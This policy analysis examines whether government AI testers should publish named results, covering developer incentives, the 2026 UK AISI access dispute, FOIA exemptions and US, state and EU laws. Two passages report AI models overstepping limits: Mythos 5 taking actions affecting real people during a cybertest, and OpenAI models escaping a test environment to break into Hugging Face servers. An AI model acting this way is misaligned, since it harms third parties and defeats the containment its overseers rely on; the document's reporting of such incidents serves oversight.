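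Amazon objected on technical grounds. Earlier that year Matt Wood, an executive in its cloud business, said NIST's test was for a simple computer vision model. He also said Amazon wanted to work with academics on a series of standardised tests, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon finds zero false positives in Rekognition testing*. Rekognition runs on Amazon's servers, but NIST requires a self-contained package that never contacts a server, so Amazon would have had to build a special version.

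That is a real burden, but Microsoft also sold face recognition through the cloud and still entered NIST's tests. It was one of the clear leaders among 45 developers in an earlier NIST search test, according to IAPP's *This little known facial recognition accuracy test has big influence*. Amazon could probably have entered too. It is unknown whether Amazon feared a poor score.

Staying out of NIST's testing did not keep Amazon's results private. Raji and Buolamwini tested its software in 2018, as any customer could, and published the error rates under Amazon's name. Customers also noticed the missing NIST score. One asked on Amazon's support forum, in a thread titled *AWS Rekognition NIST*, whether Amazon planned to have the software tested, because many contracts at the customer's company required it. The reply cited a government security authorisation, and a later post complained that the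 authorisation had nothing to do with how well the algorithm matched faces.

In October 2023 iBeta, a private laboratory accredited under a NIST programme, tested how well Amazon Rekognition detects photographs and masks held up to a camera. *Amazon Rekognition PAD Level 2 Confirmation Letter* (2023) records that the test included the product's cloud component. An outside laboratory could therefore test a cloud product, although this test measured resistance to fakes rather than accuracy at recognising people. A company that commissions such a test can normally keep a failure private, which it cannot do in the FRTE.

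Another well-known company, Clearview AI, built its search engine from photographs collected across the web. It already had police customers when it first entered NIST's test in 2021, and it has kept submitting new versions since.

### What is different about frontier developers

CAISI has agreements with only five developers. Buyers would still have plenty to compare if one of FRTE's 300 face recognition vendors dropped out, but if OpenAI left CAISI's testing, a ranking would lack some of the strongest models and the government would lose its early view of what they can do. Each of the five developers therefore has more bargaining power than any FRTE vendor.

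These companies also gain less from being ranked. OpenAI doesn't need NIST to introduce it to customers, but a poor score would be in the news within hours. A poor score for an unreleased model might put customers off a product the developer is still fixing.

Frontier developers also let testers see much more than the finished product. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI gave UK AISI internal guidance on its safety policies. But the institute's researchers are not told how the leading models are trained, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

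A developer that resents a published score could cooperate less without openly withdrawing. It could leave out a design document, or take three weeks to answer a question that used to take a day. Outsiders would see no change, because the agreement would still be in force and the model report would still mention the government testing.

A government can test a released model without the developer's help, as Raji and Buolamwini did with Amazon's. A developer's threat not to take part therefore matters mainly for tests that happen before release or need inside information.

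### When would a developer join?

A simple calculation shows why two companies might answer differently. Let *p* be the chance of a good result, *G* the value of a good result, *B* the cost of a bad one and *S* the cost of staying out, such as sales lost to competitors that have a score. The developer should join if

pG − (1 − p)B > −S.

The left side is what a developer can expect from joining, and the right side is what happens if it stays out. All the figures in the table are invented.

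| | Unknown face recognition company | Famous frontier developer | The same developer under a procurement rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a good result (*p*) | 30% | 80% | 80% |
| Value of a good result (*G*) | $5 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Cost of a bad result (*B*) | $0.5 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Cost of staying out (*S*) | Nothing | $2 million | $30 million |
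| Expected result of joining | Gain of $1.15 million | Loss of $12 million | Loss of $12 million |
| Result of staying out | No change | Loss of $2 million | Loss of $30 million |
| Decision | Joins | Stays out | Joins |

The unknown company should enter even though it will probably do badly, because joining makes sense for it with only about a 9% chance of a good result. The famous developer would need a chance of about 89%, so it should stay out even though it will probably do well. A voluntary ranking of famous developers could therefore consist mostly of those that were nearly certain to look good.

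In the last column, government agencies buy only models that have a published result. This rule doesn't raise the payoff from joining, but a developer that stays out loses $30 million in contracts. The developer joins if it is at least 64% sure of a good result.

The rule could also require a minimum score. A developer with a bad result would then lose the contracts as well, which would raise its expected loss from joining to $18 million. That is still less than the $30 million it would be certain to lose by staying out.

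Confidential reporting removes most of the value of a good result and most of the cost of a bad one. If the developer expected learning about its flaws to be worth $3 million, it would join a private test even without a rule requiring it to. This is the best argument for offering confidentiality in exchange for cooperation.

How well the procurement rule works depends on how much the government buys. A developer that earns nearly all its money from consumers and private firms may give up government contracts, and agencies would then have to do without its model. Officials who need that model may not enforce the rule, and the developer may know this.

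### Did publishing cost Britain its access?

UK AISI's experience in 2026 is the closest thing to a test of whether publishing results drives frontier developers away. In the spring, the institute published hacking scores that identified Anthropic's and OpenAI's models by name. In September, it reportedly lost early access to some of the two companies' new models.

The two events were months apart, and developers kept supplying models in between. The institute reported on a newer version of Mythos a month after its first named result for the model, as Shah (2026) described in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. It also tested the final launch version of Fable 5, according to SC Media's *Mythos level Fable model released to public*.

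The companies may not have minded high hacking scores, since a high score can help to sell a model. The institute's report of 4 August was harder to use in marketing. The institute had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with safeguards off and internet access deliberately left on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

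Four weeks later, on 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected partners without giving it to the institute first. The Financial Times reported that this had never happened before with a major model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic gave no public reason. Anyone who believes that bad publicity drives developers away could fairly have cited the timing.

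But the institute's August findings had also embarrassed OpenAI, which still let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before release. The British government emphasized this in its statement to ITPro, reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

#### The American request

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the British institute until the US government had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report. A senior American official said the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models, and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out".

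Kelly (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the request reportedly covered Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched two days earlier. The request could also explain why Mythos 5.1 was, according to Anthropic, available only to certain US organisations while the company worked with the government on wider access. Astra doesn't contradict this account, because the Americans may have finished testing it in time.

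By 11 October the US administration had changed its mind about Britain's testing of AI models, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said he was "very confident" of testing the latest models. He was less sure how long the access would last, saying that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

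On 23 October, Anthropic and the institute published follow-up reports on the August incident side by side. In November, the system card for Mythos 5.2 had a section on the institute's testing (contents list in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

#### How much the case can prove

The US government's request explains the loss of access much better than publication does. Access returned after the US government withdrew the request, and within two weeks the institute published another critical report about a named model. If publication had caused the loss, access should not have returned until the institute published less, or at least promised to.

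The case also shows that a government tester can name developers when it publishes scores, and even when it reports an embarrassing incident, without immediately losing access. This is evidence against the strong claim that frontier developers will not tolerate named results.

Publication may still make developers less cooperative. Outsiders cannot tell whether either company became slower to share internal documents after August, or whether Anthropic was relieved to have a reason to hold Mythos 5.1 back. The White House may also have disliked a foreign institute publishing findings about American models, although its official did not say so. The institute published separate studies, some months apart, but a company might find it harder to accept a regular league table that always placed it last.

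### Who controls the wording

Anthropic accepts some publicity before release when it has a say in the text. The non-profit research group METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.2 before its launch and published a summary that named the model. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version for Anthropic's system card. METR was not paid for the work and described these terms at the top of its summary.

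The result included METR's doubts about how far the model could automate AI research, so it was not simply flattery. But readers can't see what Anthropic changed, and a developer with no right to edit might have refused the test. A government could offer a narrower right, such as one to remove trade secrets and working attacks, with each removal marked in the report. The developer could still protect its design, and readers would know where it had made cuts.

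### How voluntary is American testing?

The June executive order ruled out a licensing system. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that ten days later, three days after Fable 5's launch, the Commerce Department issued the directive on foreign access that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department used powers meant for controlling exports of sensitive technology.

It acted before the order's testing process could have begun. It had apparently heard from another company that foreign adversaries could get around the models' limits on finding software flaws, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). Anthropic already had reason to take government pressure seriously. In February the Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to drop contract terms that limited the use of its models for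 mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. A federal judge found that label an unconstitutional abuse of power.

Later in June, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners, and OpenAI agreed. A source told CNN that both sides considered the model "on par" with Mythos (Gold, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*). In a memo to staff, Sam Altman said the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model" (quoted in Axios, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026).

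At the time, OpenAI's executives said the voluntary framework did not yet exist. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* concluded that working with the government on a launch "doesn't seem all that voluntary". OpenAI could legally have refused, but it had just seen a competitor lose two products.

By August, partners also needed government approval to get early access to the two companies' strongest models, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. The White House called participation voluntary, but people who spoke to CNBC disputed that. An administration official said decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies", as quoted in Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control*.

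### Does pressure remove the need for confidentiality?

If a government can make refusal expensive, it has less need to offer secrecy in return for cooperation. Suppose refusing a test raised the chance of a blocked launch by 20 percentage points, and a blocked launch would cost the famous developer in the table $100 million. The developer's expected loss from staying out would rise from $2 million to $22 million, so it would join even a named test, where its expected loss would be $12 million.

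Publishing results works only if the government punishes developers for refusing tests. Anthropic was already cooperating with CAISI when the June directive arrived, and nobody has reported that it had refused a test. The government acted on what it believed the model could do. If officials block models that look dangerous in tests, a bad result becomes more damaging to developers, which gives them a reason to avoid testing altogether.

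Confidential reporting does little to protect developers from launch restrictions, because the officials who can impose them still see the results. The companies kept working with the government anyway, which suggests that secrecy from the public is not their main reason for taking part.

The events of 2026 therefore weaken the case for keeping the broad scores of American models private to secure developers' cooperation. The US government has persuaded developers to delay launches and restrict their customers, both of which probably hurt them more than a published percentage would. The case for keeping internal documents and unfixed flaws private is as strong as before, because officials can press a company to hand over a model but would find it much harder to make its engineers explain where the safeguards are weakest.

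Britain can't apply that kind of pressure. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner quoted by The Next Web, said an institute that relies on companies volunteering their models "has no teeth", and called for compulsory testing. Yet Britain published named results for American frontier models in the spring and again in August, while CAISI, whose government could stop a launch, published no report on any such model after June. The bargaining argument implies the opposite, that Britain should have had to promise more secrecy than the United States.

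US officials can also pressure some developers more easily than others. The review that officials discussed in August would cover only closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026). Companies would not be asked to submit models that anyone can download, such as those Meta and Nvidia planned to release.

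## What does the law require to be published or kept secret?

US law leaves most of the choice about secrecy to developers and officials, so they can bargain over it. The law rarely requires an agency to publish an AI test result, and it forbids publication only for some kinds of information, mainly classified material and companies' business secrets.

### Asking for a test result

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone ask a US federal agency for its records. The agency normally has 20 working days to answer, and it must release the records unless one of nine exemptions applies. If only part of a record is exempt, the agency must release the rest where it can reasonably separate the two.

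A newspaper could therefore ask CAISI for its report on an unreleased model. Four exemptions might get in the way:

- Exemption 1 covers properly classified information.
- Exemption 3 covers information that another statute keeps secret.
- Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information "obtained from a person", which can be a company.
- Exemption 5 covers internal government documents that would be privileged in a lawsuit, such as legal advice and discussions before a decision.

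If CAISI ran the test in a classified setting, Exemption 1 would probably allow it to withhold the results. Under the 2009 executive order on classification, officials must be able to describe the damage that disclosure would do to national security, and they may not classify something merely to avoid embarrassment. Judges can review these reasons but usually defer to the officials.

Exemption 4 matters more for an unclassified test. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A design document that Anthropic gives to CAISI easily fits that description.

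A score is different, because CAISI produces it by running its own questions on the model. Courts have held that information the government generates itself is not "obtained from a person". In *Bloomberg v. Board of Governors* (2010), a federal appeals court rejected the Federal Reserve's attempt to withhold details of its loans to banks under Exemption 4. The developer could reply that CAISI's score reveals a private fact about a model it lent in confidence, and a judge might agree if the model is unreleased. The argument is much weaker for a model already sold to the public, since any customer can test it.

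Even when a request succeeds, the answer may come too late to be useful. Adam Marshall writes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* that the government's backlog of requests reached a record in the 2025 financial year, and that the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to answer a simple one. At that speed, someone who asked for records of a test of Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, 7 April 2026, would have had an answer on 25 September, after Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1.

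### When officials must refuse

The Supreme Court decided in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that the FOIA exemptions allow an agency to withhold records but do not require it to. That requirement comes from other laws, mainly the Trade Secrets Act in the case of business information. Under that act, a federal employee who discloses a company's confidential information without legal authority can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year.

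Courts have read the Trade Secrets Act as covering at least everything in Exemption 4, so when the exemption allows an official to withhold a company's design document, the Act normally requires it. A CAISI employee who isn't sure whether a percentage score counts as confidential takes a personal risk by publishing it and almost none by withholding it. The company can also sue to stop a release it learns about in advance.

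A vendor's consent removes the legal obstacle to publishing its results. Vendors consent when they apply to FRTE, and CAISI could put a similar clause in its agreements with frontier developers without a change in the law, if the developers would sign it.

### Are CAISI's agreements cooperative research agreements?

A cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, is a contract between a federal laboratory and an outside partner under the Stevenson-Wydler Act of 1980, as later amended. The government can contribute staff, equipment and services but not money. The partner can contribute money as well.

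This form of agreement closes the gap in Exemption 4. The statute forbids disclosing confidential information that the partner supplies. It also lets the laboratory protect information from the joint research for up to five years, if that information would have been confidential had the partner supplied it. This protection includes exemption from FOIA. If CAISI itself produced a score in December 2026 under such an agreement, it might be able to withhold the score until December 2031.

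It is unclear whether CAISI's agreements with developers are cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs). NIST calls them agreements, and a spokesperson described those with OpenAI and Anthropic as memorandums of understanding. NIST does use the term CRADA for the agreement it required members of its AI safety consortium, a much larger group of companies and universities, to sign. That it doesn't use the term for the testing agreements is a slight reason to think they are something else. But the statute defines a CRADA by what the parties contribute and do, so a document with another title could still qualify.

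The five-year protection might not cover CAISI's scores. Even if it does, it is optional. Under the statute, the laboratory's director "may" protect the results of joint research, so CAISI could publish a score as long as it didn't reveal anything the developer had supplied in confidence.

### The lawsuit over the testing framework

The best-known use of FOIA in this field concerns the rules for testing rather than the results. On 7 August 2026, four days after the White House said its voluntary framework was finished, the non-profit Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework's text, participants, terms and legal authority. The four were the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls.

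By the end of the month, neither the Treasury nor the Commerce bureau had acknowledged the request, according to a declaration filed by Protect Democracy (2026). The group sued on 1 September. It asked the court to order the agencies to search for the records by 15 September and release all non-exempt ones by the end of September, with a list justifying anything they withheld.

Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) argues that Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, and that companies left out of early access cannot find out why. It also argues that the information becomes outdated within weeks, because each new model goes through the review under rules outsiders cannot read.

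The complaint contrasts this with a security incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped an internal test environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About six weeks later, OpenAI published a 37-page report on what went wrong, and two independent research groups published their own analysis the same day. Protect Democracy says outside evaluators still cannot know whether the government's framework tests for this kind of failure.

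That last point is slightly at odds with the rest of the case. The group says it isn't asking for the classified benchmarks or thresholds, but a list of the failures under test could reveal part of a benchmark. The framework's text might mention escaping agents only in general terms, which would be safer to release, or not at all.

#### What the government handed over

The first records came from the White House science office in mid-September. Marcus learned little from the 132 pages except that two officials, Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

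On 15 September the two sides filed a joint report with the court, in which Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories:

- the text of the framework
- the terms on which AI companies take part in GOLD EAGLE, the government's clearinghouse for software flaws
- documents identifying the "trusted partners" that get early access to models
- records of the legal authority for the framework and the clearinghouse

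The Information described this as an agreement and reported that the later refusal departed from it. That description may overstate the conflict, since an agency can agree to search for a record and still claim an exemption once it finds one.

The refusal came in a letter of 30 October, written for all four agencies. They had found 30 records, 60 pages in total, and withheld every page, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The accompanying index gives the exemptions for each:

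| Withheld records | Pages | Exemptions cited |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters to AI companies about trusted partners, dated 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The index lists nothing described as terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

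#### How good are the government's reasons?

Exemption 1, which covers classified information, is a surprising choice for the framework, because in August a White House official told reporters that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". But the letter of 30 October says that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", which is close to the legal definition of top secret.

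Both statements could be true. The 2009 order lets an agency classify a document after someone has asked for it, if a senior official takes part in the decision. The framework might also quote a classified threshold. In that case the agencies could normally black out the number and release the rest, but they say no part of the seven pages can reasonably be separated out and released.

The government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 for Exemption 3. That law shields warnings about cyberattacks, and measures against them, that companies share with the government. It would fit a report of a flaw in hospital software very well, but it is a poor fit for rules that the government wrote itself, unless they repeat something a company supplied.

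Exemption 5 protects officials' discussions before a decision much more than the policy they adopt. The claim that it covers the framework is weaker because the White House said in August that the framework was complete and because, according to the complaint, AI companies have received it. The exemption fits the draft executive order much better, since the draft dates from nine days before the president signed the final version and reportedly includes legal discussion.

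The government also claims the presidential communications privilege, which protects advice to the president and is part of Exemption 5. Three days before the letter, a New York judge held that officials can lose this privilege by circulating a document too widely, even inside the executive branch (Engelmayer, 2026, *Opinion & Order*). That case concerned a legal memo on military strikes against boats, and the judge ordered the government to show him who had received it. His ruling doesn't bind the Washington court hearing the framework case, but Protect Democracy could apply the same reasoning to a text that went to private companies.

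The government has a better case for withholding the emails. It says it drew the trusted partners from confidential customer lists, and a customer list is a standard example of what Exemption 4 protects. But the emails name the partners officials cleared, and clearing them was the government's own decision, which weakens its case. A judge might order the release of those names without the rest of each company's list.

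Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these claims by 6 November. If Protect Democracy wins everything it has asked for, the public will learn how the government reviews models and who gets them early, but it will not see any test scores.

### Who would see the results under the bills in Congress?

#### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced S. 2938 in September 2025. The bill would make developers submit their most powerful models to a Department of Energy testing programme before putting them on the market. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, it would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and a developer that refused would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

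The bill has no clause that orders the department to publish a model's results, although Blumenthal said it would provide "the public with the information necessary to benefit from AI promises", as FedScoop reported. The programme would offer "standardized and classified testing" and give each participating developer a formal report on the risks it finds. Congress would get recommendations on how to regulate AI. The bill also mentions outside assessments as a way to maintain transparency.

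Standardised tests would make the results comparable, but only people with access to the results could compare them. The bill would therefore make reporting compulsory but keep it confidential. In mid-September 2026 its sponsors were still pressing Senate leaders for a vote, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

A newer bill from Senator Mark Warner, the Secure AI Development Act (S. 5061), would make NSA review mandatory, with penalties, according to Faegre Drinker. The NSA classifies most of its work, so it would be unlikely to publish a score unless the bill expressly required one.

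#### Putting CAISI into law

The executive branch created CAISI, so a later administration could close it. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would establish the centre by statute. The draft would also override state AI regulation for three years, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

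Making CAISI permanent by statute would make it harder to abolish or understaff, but would not by itself give anyone the right to read its findings. The statute would also need to specify what the centre must publish and when, and preferably who could order an exception.

Obernolte and Trahan later turned one part of the draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and provide transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. In August one House Democrat wanted to add rules on containing models to the bill and was pushing for a September committee session on it (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). But the Speaker signalled that the House would not act on AI before its recess, which lasted until after the November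 election.

Under House legislation described by Cybersecurity Dive, NIST and the Energy Department would help to set up research centres that evaluate models' strengths and weaknesses and hold a hackathon to test them in public. Spectators might see which model failed, but it would be hard to rank the models fairly if one attracted 200 skilled attackers and another attracted 12.

#### The September talks in the Senate

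A bipartisan group of senators was also drafting a safety bill in September and might introduce it within a week, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). The negotiators discussed a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary ask a developer to prove it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). The bill would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

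Under that plan, the secretary sees the proof, but the accounts of the talks mention no public right to see it. If the final law also cancelled the state rules on publication, the public could end up with less information than it has now, even though officials would have more.

Two other proposals put more weight on disclosure. Later in September, senators were working on a measure that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure duties for certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (H.R. 8094), introduced in March, would have developers publish their safety evaluations and benchmark performance (AI Law Wiki, 2026, *News March 26 2026*). This bill comes closest to a duty to publish scores, but unless every developer had to use the same benchmarks, each could choose the ones on which it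 did well.

In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published her own principles for AI regulation, which include a role for federal testing (Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026)). Any of these bills that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

### Laws that publish part of the picture

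#### California

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue) to publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

If CAISI had tested the model as part of that assessment, the developer would probably have to mention CAISI's role, but it would not have to reproduce CAISI's report. But the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives the state attorney general a basis for action if a company presents a worrying finding as reassuring.

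Some information goes only to officials. Developers report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Californians can't obtain these documents through the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish an annual summary of incidents, with the details anonymised and combined.

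Developers may cut material from their public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of material they cut and why, as far as they can without giving it away, and keep the full version for five years. From the description, readers can at least learn that the material exists, for example that a company had results from hacking tests and removed them for security reasons.

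California has since gone further on outside checks. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. If those organisations used the same tests, they could produce the comparable results that SB 53 lacks.

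#### New York and Illinois

New York rewrote its RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, to follow California's law closely. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks, with redactions allowed similar to those in California. They will have 72 hours to report a serious incident to the state. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive those reports and publish its own annual report on the industry. The law does not require the annual report to score or rank models.

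Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

An audit can answer questions that a benchmark can't, such as whether a company carried out the tests it promised. It is less suitable for ranking, because two companies could both pass by following their own frameworks even if one framework were far stricter. An annual audit may also cover a model that customers have stopped using, so the auditors would need to look closely at how the company treats new models.

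#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, and give it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. They must publish a summary of the data used for training. Developers of the most capable models must also test them for large-scale risks and report serious incidents to the authorities.

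A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. A company that signs its safety chapter sends the AI Office a detailed report on each such model. The company publishes only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks. It may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken the model's safeguards. The publication requirement is rather weak, because a company could argue that publication isn't necessary.

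The European Commission can also test a model itself, but the Act doesn't require it to publish the score. It must publish a list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk, though the list doesn't include any measure of how dangerous each one is.

### Does any of them require a ranking?

Disclosures under the state laws already identify the company, but readers have no common test for comparing models. Suppose one developer reports that its model solved 65% of a set of hacking challenges, and another reports that its experts found "no significant increase in risk". Both companies may have obeyed SB 53, but nobody can rank their models from these results.

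In the table, "none reported" means that public accounts of a proposal describe no such duty.

| Measure | Status | Who learns what | Named, comparable scores for the public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Bill; sponsors sought a vote in September 2026 | Officials see classified results; each developer gets a report | No |
| Secure AI Development Act (S. 5061) | Bill | The NSA reviews models | None reported |
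| Great American AI Act | House draft, June 2026 | Depends on what CAISI chooses to publish | None reported |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill | Auditors examine developers; developers provide transparency reports | None reported |
| Senate duty-of-care proposal | Under negotiation in September 2026 | The commerce secretary can request proof of safety measures | None reported |
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (H.R. 8094) | House bill, March 2026 | The public gets developers' evaluations and benchmark results | Named; no common test reported |
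| California SB 53 | In force | The public gets frameworks and summaries; officials get incident reports | Named, but not comparable |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | The public gets frameworks and an annual state report; officials get incident reports | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027; audits from 2028 | Independent auditors examine each large developer | None reported |
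| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force; the code is voluntary | Officials get detailed reports; the public may get summaries | No |
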